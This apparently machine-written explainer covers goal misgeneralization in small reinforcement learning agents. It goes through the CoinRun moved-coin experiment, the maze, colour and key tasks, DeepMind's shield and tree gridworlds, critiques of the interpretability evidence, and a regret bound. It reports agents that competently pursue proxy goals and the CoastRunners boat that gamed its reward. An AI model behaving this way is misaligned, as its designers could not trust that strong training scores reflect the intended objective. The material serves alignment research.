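# Goal misgeneralization in small reinforcement learning agents, and why it was not demonstrated before 2021

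## Background: reinforcement learning, inner alignment and the claim to be tested

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. The best-known case dates from June 2021. A small team trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game that gives a reward only for reaching a coin at the far right of each level, and then moved the coin. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

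jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, announced the result on the web forum LessWrong (jbkjr is a username), and Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave it a full academic treatment a year later. In between, the team dropped its first name for the phenomenon, "objective robustness failure", for one that Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, had proposed. The coin has since become a stock example. It appears in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as the illustration of how an AI model can draw the wrong lesson from its training, and researchers still study the problem in agents of this size: Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than a hundred of them on small mazes to predict which goals they would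 carry into unfamiliar surroundings.

### How an agent learns to reach a coin

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to get more reward in an environment, usually a game or a simulation. At each timestep the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and sometimes the environment returns a reward. The agent's rule for turning observations into actions is its policy, which in the work described here is a neural network. Training adjusts the network to increase the total reward, without labels showing which actions are right.

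CoinRun, a convenient example, is a game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built at OpenAI and first published in December 2018 (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). The observation is a 64 by 64 pixel colour image centred on the character, with two small squares painted in a corner to show how fast the character is moving. The actions include running and jumping. The reward is zero at every timestep except the one at which the character touches the coin. The level ends then, or when the character dies, or after 1,000 timesteps. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.999 per timestep, which slightly favours reaching the coin sooner. With a coin reward of 10, as in the version the 2021 team used, reaching the coin in 50 timesteps is worth about 9.5 at the start of the level, and reaching it in 500 is worth about 6.1.

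These agents were trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO works in rounds. In each round, the current policy plays many copies of the game at once for a fixed number of timesteps. The algorithm then works out whether each action went better or worse than expected, and changes the network to make the better actions more likely. The updated policy plays the next round. In the CoinRun experiments of Cobbe and colleagues, 256 copies of the game ran for 256 timesteps each, so a round yielded 65,536 timesteps and a training run of 256 million timesteps took about 3,900 rounds.

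The network has two outputs, because judging whether an action went better than expected requires an estimate of what to expect. The actor is the policy, and gives a probability for each possible action. The critic estimates the discounted reward still to come from the present position. An action's advantage, *A*, is the discounted reward that followed it minus the critic's estimate beforehand. Suppose the critic's estimate just before a jump is 6, and the character then clears the obstacle and collects a coin worth 9 after discounting. The advantage is +3, and training makes that jump more likely in similar positions. If the character had died instead, the advantage would have been −6.

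PPO also limits how far one round can move the policy. Writing *r* for the ratio between the new probability of an action and the old one, the algorithm maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(r\,A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where ε is typically 0.2 and "clip" holds the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. If the jump had a probability of 0.50, the objective stops improving once the probability passes 0.60, however good the jump turned out to be. This keeps one lucky stretch of play from wrecking the policy.

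In this set-up, the critic's estimate shapes the actor during training but plays no part in choosing actions. The actor runs without the critic after training, so its behaviour can diverge from the critic's estimate, as it did in the 2021 agents. The reward reaches the network only through training updates and is not in the image, so removing the reward function after training would not change how the agent plays.

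### Proxies and distribution shift

An agent that trains on a handful of levels tends to memorize them. Cobbe and colleagues measured this using procedural generation, in which an algorithm makes the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited and some can be held back for testing. Their better agents used IMPALA-CNN, an image-processing network from 2018. When trained on 100 levels, these agents solved 99 percent of those levels but only 67 percent of new ones. When trained on 16,000, they solved about 98 percent of both.

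That is good evidence of general skill at CoinRun, but it doesn't show which goal the agent pursues, because the coin was at the far right in the test levels too. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward on every level, and more levels of the same kind could not have distinguished the two goals. The coin is the intended objective, which is what the agent is rewarded for reaching. The right-hand end is a proxy, something that coincides with the reward in training but may not do so later. Finding out which of the two a policy pursues requires a distribution shift, a difference between the training and test situations, such as moving the coin. The goal that best describes what the agent then does is its behavioral objective.

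Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) imagined nearly the same test in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, two years before the coin result. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It is then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, where it might go to the doors or to the red objects. They added in a footnote that it might also fail to do anything sensible.

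Their last possibility is a capability failure, the usual way a trained system breaks. Vladimir Mikulik, one of the co-authors, argued in *2-D Robustness* (2019) that researchers should distinguish this from the case where the skills carry over and the objective does not. He wrote that for some systems, one might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives a reason the distinction matters in practice. If an agent plans by using one learned model to predict the outcomes of its actions and another to score those outcomes, better predictions would normally reduce its mistakes. But if the scoring is biased, better predictions make the agent more effective at reaching the wrong outcome.

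A proxy in the training data makes goal misgeneralization possible but not certain. Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions. The training levels must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new environments, and some proxy must match the reward in training but diverge from it afterwards. Whether the agent then follows the proxy depends on the inductive bias of the network and the algorithm, meaning their tendency to settle on one solution when the data allow several. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to favour proxies that are simpler than the intended objective, such as "keep going right" in a platform game, or that give more frequent feedback.

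### The boat and the coin

A trained agent can also do the wrong thing because its designers rewarded the wrong thing. The standard example dates from 2016, when researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not directly for progress round the course. They assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent did at finishing the race. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei reported in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that the boat instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its average score was 20 percent higher than human players'.

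This is reward misspecification, meaning that the reward does not match what the designers want. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes this case to reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for steps along the way to a goal. The rewards for the targets changed which policy earned the most reward, and the agent found that policy.

The boat and the CoinRun agent look alike on video, since each is skilfully doing something pointless, but their scores differ. The boat does very well by the reward it trained on, while the CoinRun agent, as Langosco and colleagues point out, does badly by its own training reward whenever it misses the coin. To correct the boat's behaviour, OpenAI's researchers would have had to change what the game rewarded. CoinRun's reward needs no correction, because a coin gives a reward of 10 wherever it lies, so the range of levels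 on which the agent trains has to change instead.

This distinction is less clear than it sounds. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) use "task specification" to cover the choice of training environment as well as the reward, so on their usage, placing every coin at the far right was a bad specification. Yet *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with the 2020 piece, presents goal misgeneralization as something that can happen even when the specification is correct. The two positions are compatible only if "specification" in the 2022 paper means the reward function alone. That narrower meaning is the useful one for comparing the boat with the coin.

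### Outer alignment, inner alignment and bottle caps

Alignment researchers call the boat's behavior a failure of outer alignment, the problem of choosing an objective that captures what the designers want. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the trained system to pursue the objective it was trained on. The CoinRun agent is an inner alignment failure in this loose sense, and jbkjr and Langosco wrote "objective robustness/inner alignment" as if the two were one topic.

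Hubinger and colleagues defined inner alignment more strictly. They were concerned with mesa-optimizers, trained systems that themselves search through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an internally represented objective, called the mesa-objective. For them, inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the training objective, so a system that does no internal search has no inner alignment problem.

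On this account, whether a system is an optimizer depends on how it works internally and cannot be settled by watching its behaviour. Their example is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in the bottle but runs no search for ways to do so, because a human designer did the searching. One can still assign the cap the trivial behavioral objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

The CoinRun agent is a harder case than the bottle cap. Its network might contain something like a planner that works out routes to the right-hand edge, or it might contain a bundle of reflexes, such as holding right on clear ground and jumping when a buzzsaw is close. Both would produce the same video, and "get to the right-hand end" would describe both equally well. PPO builds no planner into the network, although Hubinger and colleagues thought that training could in principle produce one in any sufficiently expressive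 system. Langosco and colleagues leave the question open, stating that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization".

### The claim that the result came late

The CoinRun experiment is simple enough to raise the question of why nobody ran it sooner. One possible answer is that the field overlooked an easy and valuable experiment. Spelled out, that answer has five premises:

1. The agents of 2021 show a failure of inner alignment.
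2. Producing them required nothing that was unavailable before 2019.
3. Nobody had shown the phenomenon before.
4. Researchers had the means to show it and lacked only attention to the question.
5. The delay cost something.

Parts of the argument have been published. The third premise comes from the team itself, as jbkjr and Langosco wrote of objective robustness failures, "To date, there has not been an empirical demonstration". The closest text to the fourth is a comment by Shah on their post, welcoming the fact that the experiments had "finally been run". "Finally" suggests that the experiments were overdue but doesn't explain the delay. On the fifth, the team hoped that the coin example would draw attention to inner alignment as the CoastRunners boat had done for reward specification. The boat example had been circulating since December 2016, so if such examples matter, the four and a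 half years without a counterpart for inner alignment might have mattered too.

Whether the first premise is true depends on the definition of inner alignment, and the choice of definition also affects the third premise. Under the strict definition, nobody has shown that the CoinRun agent is an example of inner alignment failure. Under the loose definition it is one, but so is any earlier agent that competently pursued the wrong goal after its environment changed, which adds candidates for the first demonstration.

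The second premise likewise does not establish the fourth. PPO dates from July 2017, the IMPALA network from February 2018 and CoinRun from December 2018, so the second premise holds by a matter of weeks, and only if the original CoinRun would have served as well as the later version the team used. That version belongs to Procgen, a collection of procedurally generated games that OpenAI researchers released in December 2019. Even if all the parts were available, it would not follow that attention was the only thing missing. Researchers might have lacked a clear enough idea of what to look for, or have thought the outcome too obvious to be worth the trouble.

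The fifth premise is the hardest to check because it depends on what people would have done with the result in 2019. The closest evidence is what they did with it after 2021.

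## The CoinRun experiment of 2021

The experiment required changing only the position of the coin in the game. Langosco and colleagues used the Procgen version of CoinRun and kept its reward, which is 10 for touching the coin and 0 for everything else. An agent that dies receives no penalty but loses the chance to reach the coin. They trained the agent for 200 million timesteps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. With that many levels, the agent could not succeed by memorizing a few routes.

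The network chose each action from a single image and had no memory of earlier images. Each image shows only the part of the level around the character, so the coin is usually out of sight at the start. An agent seeking the coin has to run right until the coin appears and then steer towards it. An agent that only runs right skips the steering, which hardly mattered on the training levels because the coin was at the right-hand end.

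For the test, the team generated levels with the coin in a random reachable place, which the agent had never encountered in training. In training, reaching the far right meant touching the coin, which ended the level. If the character missed the coin in a test level, it could reach the wall with the level still running, which was also new to the agent. The level then continued until the character died or the 1,000 timesteps ran out.

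### What the agent did with a moved coin

In a comment on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, Shah wrote that the agent ignored the moved coin, ran to the right-hand end while still avoiding obstacles and enemies, and jumped there. Langosco and colleagues saw consistent behaviour across ten random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, including the network's starting weights, so the result did not depend on a single run.

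The team counted a missed coin as goal misgeneralization only if the character went on to reach the end of the level. If the character died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end, they counted it as a capability failure. For comparison, the slides that Langosco and colleagues prepared for their 2022 conference talk include a capability failure that they caused by changing the contrast of the images the agent receives.

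In the 2022 paper, the team measured capability failures on training levels, where the coin is typically at the end, and goal misgeneralization on test levels, where the coin's position is random. The capability measurement shows whether an agent can still play the game at all. Because the two rates come from different levels, subtracting both from 100% does not give the share of test levels on which the agent got the coin. The 2021 post was simpler in this respect, since the team ran every agent on the test levels and sorted the outcomes.

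### The invisible coin

An agent that ignored coins would still collect some, because some lie on its path. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would run into the coin if the coin were invisible, and used the corresponding failure rate as a baseline.

Suppose that on 100 test levels a right-running agent's path crosses the spot of an invisible coin 40 times. It misses the other 60. If the real agent, which can see the coin, misses only 50, then seeing the coin must have changed what it did on some of the levels. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

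The coin had some effect even on the agent that had never seen a moved coin, which reached the end without the coin less often than the baseline did. This conflicts with the team's statement that at test time the agent "generally ignores the coin completely".

It is harder to tell whether that effect comes from attraction to the coin. The natural explanation is that the agent has a weak tendency to go for coins, too weak to make it change course reliably. It would be odd if training had left no such tendency, since a coin was in view at the end of every successful level. But a coin in an unfamiliar place might also sometimes confuse the agent, so that it gets stuck or dies when it would otherwise have reached the end. This would lower the count of missed coins without any attraction to the coin, and the comparison alone is not enough to separate the two explanations.

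A later replication used a cruder baseline and found a small gap between it and the trained agent. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin on 59.13 percent of them. Their baseline, a program that switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right, whatever is on the screen, got the coin on 55.50 percent. They thought it plausible that the difference of 3.63 percentage points came merely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

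With 50,000 levels, the sampling error is only a few tenths of a point, so the gap is real. It is harder to interpret, because this baseline, unlike the trained agent, can neither see the coin nor play the game. The invisible-coin baseline is a better test of whether seeing the coin matters, because it is meant to remove only the coin. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score looks quite different from the 2022 figure, and that a member of the 2022 team confirmed the difference in baselines and considered their scoring reasonable.

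Individual levels are more informative here than either percentage. Armstrong and colleagues show one level in which the agent reaches the right-hand wall and jumps against it indefinitely, while the coin is in plain view a little way behind. In another, monsters hold the agent up on the left, and it never takes a coin that it could have reached with a direct jump. The 2021 scheme would count this as a capability failure, although an agent that aimed more for the coin would have got the reward.

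"Ignores the coin" therefore describes where the agent goes fairly well, but overstates how little it responds to the coin. The agent doesn't turn back for a coin it has passed, even one in full view, but it also doesn't behave as though the coin were invisible. It also gets the coin more often than the phrase may suggest. In the replication it did so on most levels, largely because the corridor runs from left to right and puts many coins in its way. The wrong goal doesn't explain all of the 41 percent of levels where it missed the coin. Armstrong and colleagues later used their own method to retrain their agent to seek the coin, and it still reached the coin on only 71.70 percent of levels, though the retraining was short, at 100,000 timesteps.

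### A few moved coins in training

To see how stable the failure was, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying the chance that a training level had a randomly placed coin from 0 to 20 percent. Otherwise, the coin lay at the end of the level. A 2 percent chance was enough for a large improvement on the test levels, and higher percentages helped further. A commenter on the 2021 post, adamShimi, read the team's graph as showing that 2 percent of random coins cut the frequency of goal misgeneralization to about a third.

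Two percent of the 100,000 training levels is just 2,000, and an agent that only runs right will still hit the coin on many of those. At the rate Armstrong and colleagues measured, it would miss the coin on roughly 800. Those are the only training levels where running right and going for the coin earn noticeably different rewards.

Levels in which the agent misses the coin may affect training more than their number suggests, however, because the character can stay in the level until the time limit. If an ordinary level takes 100 timesteps and one with a missed coin takes the full 1,000, then 0.8 percent of the levels played would supply about 7.5 percent of the timesteps the agent learns from. This is a rough estimate, and the share would shrink as the agent learned to collect the coins, but it makes the 2 percent result less surprising.

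The result rules out the explanation that the original agent failed because this kind of network cannot recognize a coin away from the wall or steer towards it. An agent with the same design and algorithm goes for the coin once a few training levels reward it for doing so. The original agent failed because its training levels did not distinguish going for the coin from going to the wall.

The remedy is easy to apply only if the designers already know which proxy to separate from the goal. The team scattered the coins because they had set out to separate the coin from the end of the level. Designers who had never thought about the coin's position would have had no reason to vary it, and they would have seen no sign of a problem in the agent's excellent score on ordinary new levels.

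Random coins may also have had a drawback. In a comment, adamShimi noticed that capability failures in the 2021 graph became more frequent as random coins became more common. adamShimi guessed that a small number of random coins might show the model, before it is competent enough, that it should be doing something more complicated than running right, and wondered how to check this. The guess fits with the idea that the coin is a distraction.

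Shah and other researchers at DeepMind reproduced the failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). When they put the coin in the middle of the level, an agent trained in the usual way went to the end and typically ignored the coin. They then trained an agent with every coin placed somewhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level, instead of scattering a few coins across the whole level. This agent collected coins placed anywhere in the level.

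This adds to the 2 percent result, because Langosco and colleagues had mixed a few levels of the test kind into training, and their agents might simply have learned those levels too. The DeepMind agent had never seen a coin in the left-hand four fifths of a level in training. Weakening the link between the coin and the end wall was apparently enough, without showing the agent every place where a coin could be.

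### Looking inside the network

The behaviour did not show what the network was responding to. The team first investigated this with interpretability tools, which are meant to explain a network's outputs from its internal activity. Jacob Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI had published such tools in a 2020 article, *Understanding RL Vision*, which examined an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun. Their method breaks the activity in a layer of the network into a few features, each of which tends to be active for a particular kind of thing in the image, such as a buzzsaw. It then estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the critic's estimate of future reward, a step called attribution.

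In the 2020 analysis, the coin appeared to raise the critic's estimate, which might have suggested to a reader that the agent was pursuing the coin. But when jbkjr and Langosco ran the published agent on levels where the coin had been moved, it went past the coin, as their own had. They then applied the same tools to those levels and found that the coin generally no longer received any positive attribution.

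The features changed too. On ordinary levels, one feature seemed to detect coins. On the levels with randomly placed coins, several features responded to images containing coins, some of which also contained buzzsaws or coloured ground, but none seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings. The team called these results "somewhat inconclusive": the network was sensitive to the coin in some way, but they couldn't tell how.

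The researchers tracked the critic's value estimate throughout one test level. It rose far more when the character was about to reach the end wall than when the coin was in view. Although they thought it plausible, but not certain, that the estimate also responded to the coin, they concluded that both the critic and the actor had learned to favour the proxy.

Hilton agreed in a comment on the post that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level, but questioned the methods. Hilton pointed out that CoinRun has two slightly different versions, and that the Procgen version lacks the grey squares in the corner of the image. The published agent had trained on the original version, while the team's modified levels came from Procgen. The agent therefore faced two changes at once, the moved coin and the missing squares, and either could have altered its internal activity.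 Hilton noted that the article's supplementary material included an agent trained on each version, so the team could have separated the two effects.

Hilton also commented on the team's use of the modified levels both to select the most important features and to measure how much each contributed to the critic's estimate. If the coin mattered less on those levels, the procedure might not have selected a coin feature, and the results would then have shown no contribution from the coin even if some remained. He suggested selecting the features on ordinary levels and measuring their contributions on the modified ones.

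Even a real drop in the coin's contribution could have two causes. The earlier layers might respond less strongly to a coin in an unfamiliar place, or the later layers might give the same response less weight in the estimate. Hilton expected a mixture of both. The distinction matters for understanding what the agent has learned, because failing to detect a moved coin is a different fault from detecting it and giving it no value.

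Hilton also warned that a feature's example images can mislead, because the method chooses the images that activate the feature most strongly. A feature that gives only a little weight to coins may still have a coin in nearly every example. In the 2020 article, one feature's examples all contained buzzsaws, but the feature often responded to platforms without them.

These criticisms weaken the claim that the critic had stopped assigning value to the coin, but they don't affect the behavioural result. Langosco and colleagues were more cautious in the 2022 paper, where they published simpler attribution maps showing how strongly a small change in each pixel would alter the critic's estimate. The sign of the effect was often hard to interpret. Buzzsaws, for instance, sometimes seemed to raise the estimate. The team therefore looked only at the size of the effect, which was large for the end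 wall and occasionally large for the coin, enemies and buzzsaws. They concluded that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, and that the coin might still matter somewhat.

### Removing the coin and opening the wall

Every level ends in a tall wall, so the agent's behaviour on the test levels had at least two explanations. It could have learned to run right, or it could equally have learned to head for a tall, left-facing wall. An agent with either goal would behave the same way on ordinary levels and on levels where only the coin has moved. Changing the game in other ways and watching the agent is a more direct test of what it responds to.

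Langosco and colleagues therefore tested the critic and the actor separately. Over 950 images, the presence of a coin made no difference to the critic's estimate. This is better evidence than the attribution maps, which measure sensitivity to tiny changes in pixels, because what matters to a player is whether there is a coin.

To test the actor, the researchers let the character pass through the end wall. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, while an agent that runs right should keep going. The agent kept going in all 114 trials, so the true rate of stopping at the wall is unlikely to be above about 3 percent.

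The critic behaved differently in the same test. It gave its highest estimate to the spot just before the wall, but the character ran through that spot and kept going. The actor and critic had learned different proxies, a direction and a location respectively, so the team's 2021 conclusion that both had come to favour the proxy was right only in outline.

### Why the actor and the critic can disagree

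The actor and the critic share the layers that process the image but have separate outputs. Because rewards are discounted, the critic's correct output depends on how far away the coin is, and estimating it requires some sign of how near the end is. The wall is a good sign because it is much bigger than the coin and, on the training levels, was always there when the coin was.

The actor only has to choose an action. On the training levels, moving right was nearly always a good choice wherever the character was, so the actor could do well with almost no information about the character's position. It needed information about the nearest gap or enemy, but otherwise it could keep moving right.

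Training does not force the actor and critic to be consistent in situations it never contains. The critic affects the actor only during training, through the advantage. On levels with the coin beside the wall, running right leads to the wall, the critic's estimate rises as the wall gets closer, and the agent then reaches the coin roughly as predicted. The actor succeeds and the critic's predictions are accurate, so PPO has no error to correct. No training level contained anything beyond the wall, so no update taught the actor to stop there.

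The same separation may explain how the agent can do slightly better than the invisible-coin baseline even though the critic's estimate doesn't depend on the coin. The actor could have kept a weak response to coins that the critic lacks. The published tests are consistent with this but don't establish it.

The split also limits what the interpretability work could have shown, even without the problems Hilton identified. Most of that work traced the critic's estimate back to the image. A perfect account of that estimate would have led back to the wall, but the character runs straight through the wall when it can.

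## Mazes, keys and gridworlds: other small-agent demonstrations

In CoinRun, the actor learned to follow a direction. Langosco and colleagues also built three other tasks from Procgen games. In each, the reward coincided during training with a place, a colour, or a tool that the agent needed to reach the reward. Other researchers have since repeated or re-examined these tasks with more agents and tighter controls, and the two maze results in particular now look less simple than they did in 2022.

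### A place instead of an object

Procgen's Maze game puts a mouse in a maze with cheese at a random spot, and the mouse earns a reward of 10 for reaching it. Langosco and colleagues used an idea of Evan Hubinger's and changed the game so that the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When they put the cheese in random places again for the test, the agent ignored it and went to the top right corner.

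A maze is a clearer test than CoinRun, where an agent that only runs right still hits many coins. In a maze, the paths to the cheese and the corner often split at a junction, and the agent's turn there shows which it is heading for.

The team then weakened the link between cheese and corner by training more agents with the cheese anywhere inside a square region at the top right, with sides from 1 to 16 squares. The agents did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was "quite large". This somewhat surprised the team, because the exact corner was already an unreliable place to find cheese at much smaller region sizes.

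Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, measured this in fifteen of the trained networks, one for each region size from 1 to 15, on mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares. The agents trained with regions of size 1 and 2 never pursued cheese outside the top right five-by-five squares. By contrast, the agent trained with a region of size 5 was run in 10,000 mazes, and it reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of the 5,239 in which it had to choose at a junction and the cheese lay outside its training region.

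Distance accounted for many of the exceptions. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when it was far from the corner, or far from the junction, either along the path or in a straight line. A statistical model using these three distances predicted the outcome in 82.4 percent of the mazes, against 71.4 percent for always guessing that the agent would get the cheese. The effect of straight-line distance from the junction is odd because the mouse cannot walk through walls, so a good planner would care only about path length. Mini and colleagues took this as a sign that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent to pursue it, although they were less sure of this effect than that of path length. They concluded that the network pursues more than one goal, depending on the circumstances.

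"It goes to the corner and ignores the cheese" therefore fairly describes an agent that always found cheese in the same place, but it fits the size 5 agent poorly. As the cheese region grew, the corner's pull persisted well beyond the size at which agents stopped ignoring the cheese outright. Mini and colleagues repeated the analysis for every region size from 3 to 15, with about 550 mazes for each. In all thirteen agents, cheese far from the corner was less likely to attract the mouse, even after allowing for its distance from the junction. A region of size 15 covers 36 percent of the largest maze.

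### Colour, shape and a line that the agent could not see

In their second maze task, Langosco and colleagues removed location as a clue. They replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line and placed it at random in every training maze. At test time the maze held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to match either the colour or the shape of its old target. It occasionally got stuck in a corner, but otherwise it went for the yellow gem 89 percent of the time. That figure comes from 102 trials and excludes those in which the agent could reach the gem only by crossing the red line.

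Here the agent's choice is less clearly a mistake. The training reward was for an object that was both yellow and a line, and neither test object was both. The team acknowledged that choosing the gem is goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted lines.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more serious problem with the images the agent receives. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks it to 64 by 64. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line in about half and the gem in about a fifth. The remaining objects were one to four pixels in size. If the two losses were independent, both objects would be visible in only about 40 percent of mazes. When the gem is the only object visible, going to it is not evidence that the agent prefers its colour.

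They therefore built a cleaner version of the task, with five-by-five mazes that had no dead ends and objects redrawn in pure colours that survive the shrinking. Training one agent now took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train hundreds of agents that differed only in their random seed. They tested each agent on 1,000 new levels. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20 percent of the time, so they treated a rate of 80 percent as a full preference.

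The test with the red line and the yellow gem reproduced the earlier result. Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. This is probably because the network receives an image as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is high in both red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using only the red grid or only the green grid, and training rewards both equally. An agent that relies on the green grid can barely see a red line, so it heads for the gem. The same agent can easily see a green line, which also has the right shape.

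On this account, much of the apparent preference for colour over shape came from an arbitrary choice of colour channel. The evidence is good but incomplete. On plain black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, and this choice explained 56 percent of the variation in how they chose between the gem and the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a stronger relationship. They also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on black, where only one channel carries information. They expected these agents to favour a yellow line over a red gem, but the agents split about evenly, which the researchers could not explain.

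In their largest batch, chance alone made some agents behave very differently from the rest. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line, varying only the random seed, and tested each on eleven pairs of objects. One agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement whenever both lines were of a single pure colour. Training scores would not have distinguished these two agents from the others.

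### Keys, shields and trees

The remaining Procgen task, Keys and Chests, tested whether an agent would mistake a means for an end. Matthew Barnett proposed it in 2019, and Langosco and colleagues adapted it from the game Heist. The agent walks through a maze and picks up any key it touches. Touching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests.

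The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest and the number of keys limited the agent's reward. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys it already held, which the game displays at the top right of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode doing this with chests still unopened.

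These two mistakes reduce the agent's reward by very different amounts. At the team's discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 100 timesteps before the last chest takes only about 10 percent off that chest's value, whereas chasing the keys in the display loses the remaining chests altogether. The team described the agent's behavioral objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. This objective mixes the means (keys) with the end (chests), much as the size 5 maze agent's mixed the cheese with the corner.

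Shah and other DeepMind researchers found a similar confusion in a smaller world, one of two they built for *Goal Misgeneralization*, which also covers larger systems, including language models. Their monster world is a 14 by 14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gets a reward of +1 for an apple and −1 for colliding with a monster. If it is carrying a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield, and there is no penalty. The best policy is to concentrate on collecting shields while monsters remain, and then on apples.

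The researchers kept these rules for the test but made the episodes longer. They trained one set of agents in episodes of 25 timesteps and then let them play for 200. Some monsters are nearly always left during the first 25 timesteps, so "collect shields" and "collect shields while there are monsters" lead to much the same behaviour. In the longer game, the agents often destroyed every monster and then kept gathering shields that were no longer useful, at the expense of apples. They ended up with more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on the full 200 timesteps. They still collected some apples, so their goal lay somewhere between the intended one and an unconditional preference for shields.

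Agents trained on 100-timestep episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-timestep episodes. Both had met monster-free situations in training, and once the monsters were gone they picked up shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random. Longer episodes fixed the problem in the same way as placing the coin at random in a few CoinRun levels. DeepMind trained these agents with V-MPO, so the effect does not depend on PPO. The researchers trained ten agents for each episode length, dropped the best and the worst, and averaged the results of the other eight.

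The new situation in the monster world came about through the agent's own success. DeepMind's other gridworld takes this further, because learning never stops and there is no separate test. The agent lives on a grid of 10 by 10 squares with at most ten trees, and gets +1 for each tree that it chops down. New trees appear with a probability that depends on the number *n* still standing:

$$r = \max\!\left(10^{-6},\ 0.3 \times \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right).$$

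With nine trees left, a new one appears in about 29 percent of timesteps, and with one tree left, in about 9 percent. With none left, the chance is one in a million, so an agent that cuts down the last tree has in effect ended its supply of trees.

At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually ten trees. At this stage chopping faster always brought more reward, so the agent's experience did not distinguish "chop as fast as possible" from "chop sustainably". As it became competent, it cleared all the trees in most of the 256 parallel copies of the world, and then received almost no reward for a long time. It later learned to leave the last few trees alone, and eventually to chop freely only when seven or more were standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth to zero, the trees never grew back and the reward never recovered.

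The tree world is the weakest evidence of a settled wrong goal among these cases, because the agent gave up the habit once it had experienced scarcity. But it does show that an agent can cause the distribution shift itself, since a policy that improves can change the conditions in which its proxy worked.

### When a proxy wins

Langosco and colleagues' two conditions, varied training and a proxy that stops matching the reward at test time, both follow from the definition of goal misgeneralization. Without varied training, the agent's skills break down in a new level, which is a capability failure. Because the agent scored well in training, whatever it was pursuing must have been correlated with the reward there, and if that correlation holds at test time, nothing goes wrong.

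The experiments also show that meeting both conditions does not guarantee goal misgeneralization. DeepMind's CoinRun agent trained with slightly scattered coins met both, since running right was still a very reliable way to reach the coin, but it learned the intended goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained their agents identically, yet some went for the green line and others for the gem.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out how rarely a proxy must fail in training for it to survive. They call a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the usual corner is one. In a "distinguishing" level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a fixed amount. Suppose that a share α of the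 training levels are distinguishing, and that the score on each level runs from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each of these, so

$$\text{average shortfall} \le \alpha \times 1 + (1-\alpha)\times 0 = \alpha .$$

Real training never reaches the exact optimum but stops within some margin ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. With a margin of 2 percent, for instance, a mouse that always goes to the corner would be good enough even if the cheese were elsewhere in 1 percent of the training mazes. The theorem proves that such a policy is possible but doesn't show how likely training is to find it, because the proof makes no assumptions about the network's inductive bias.

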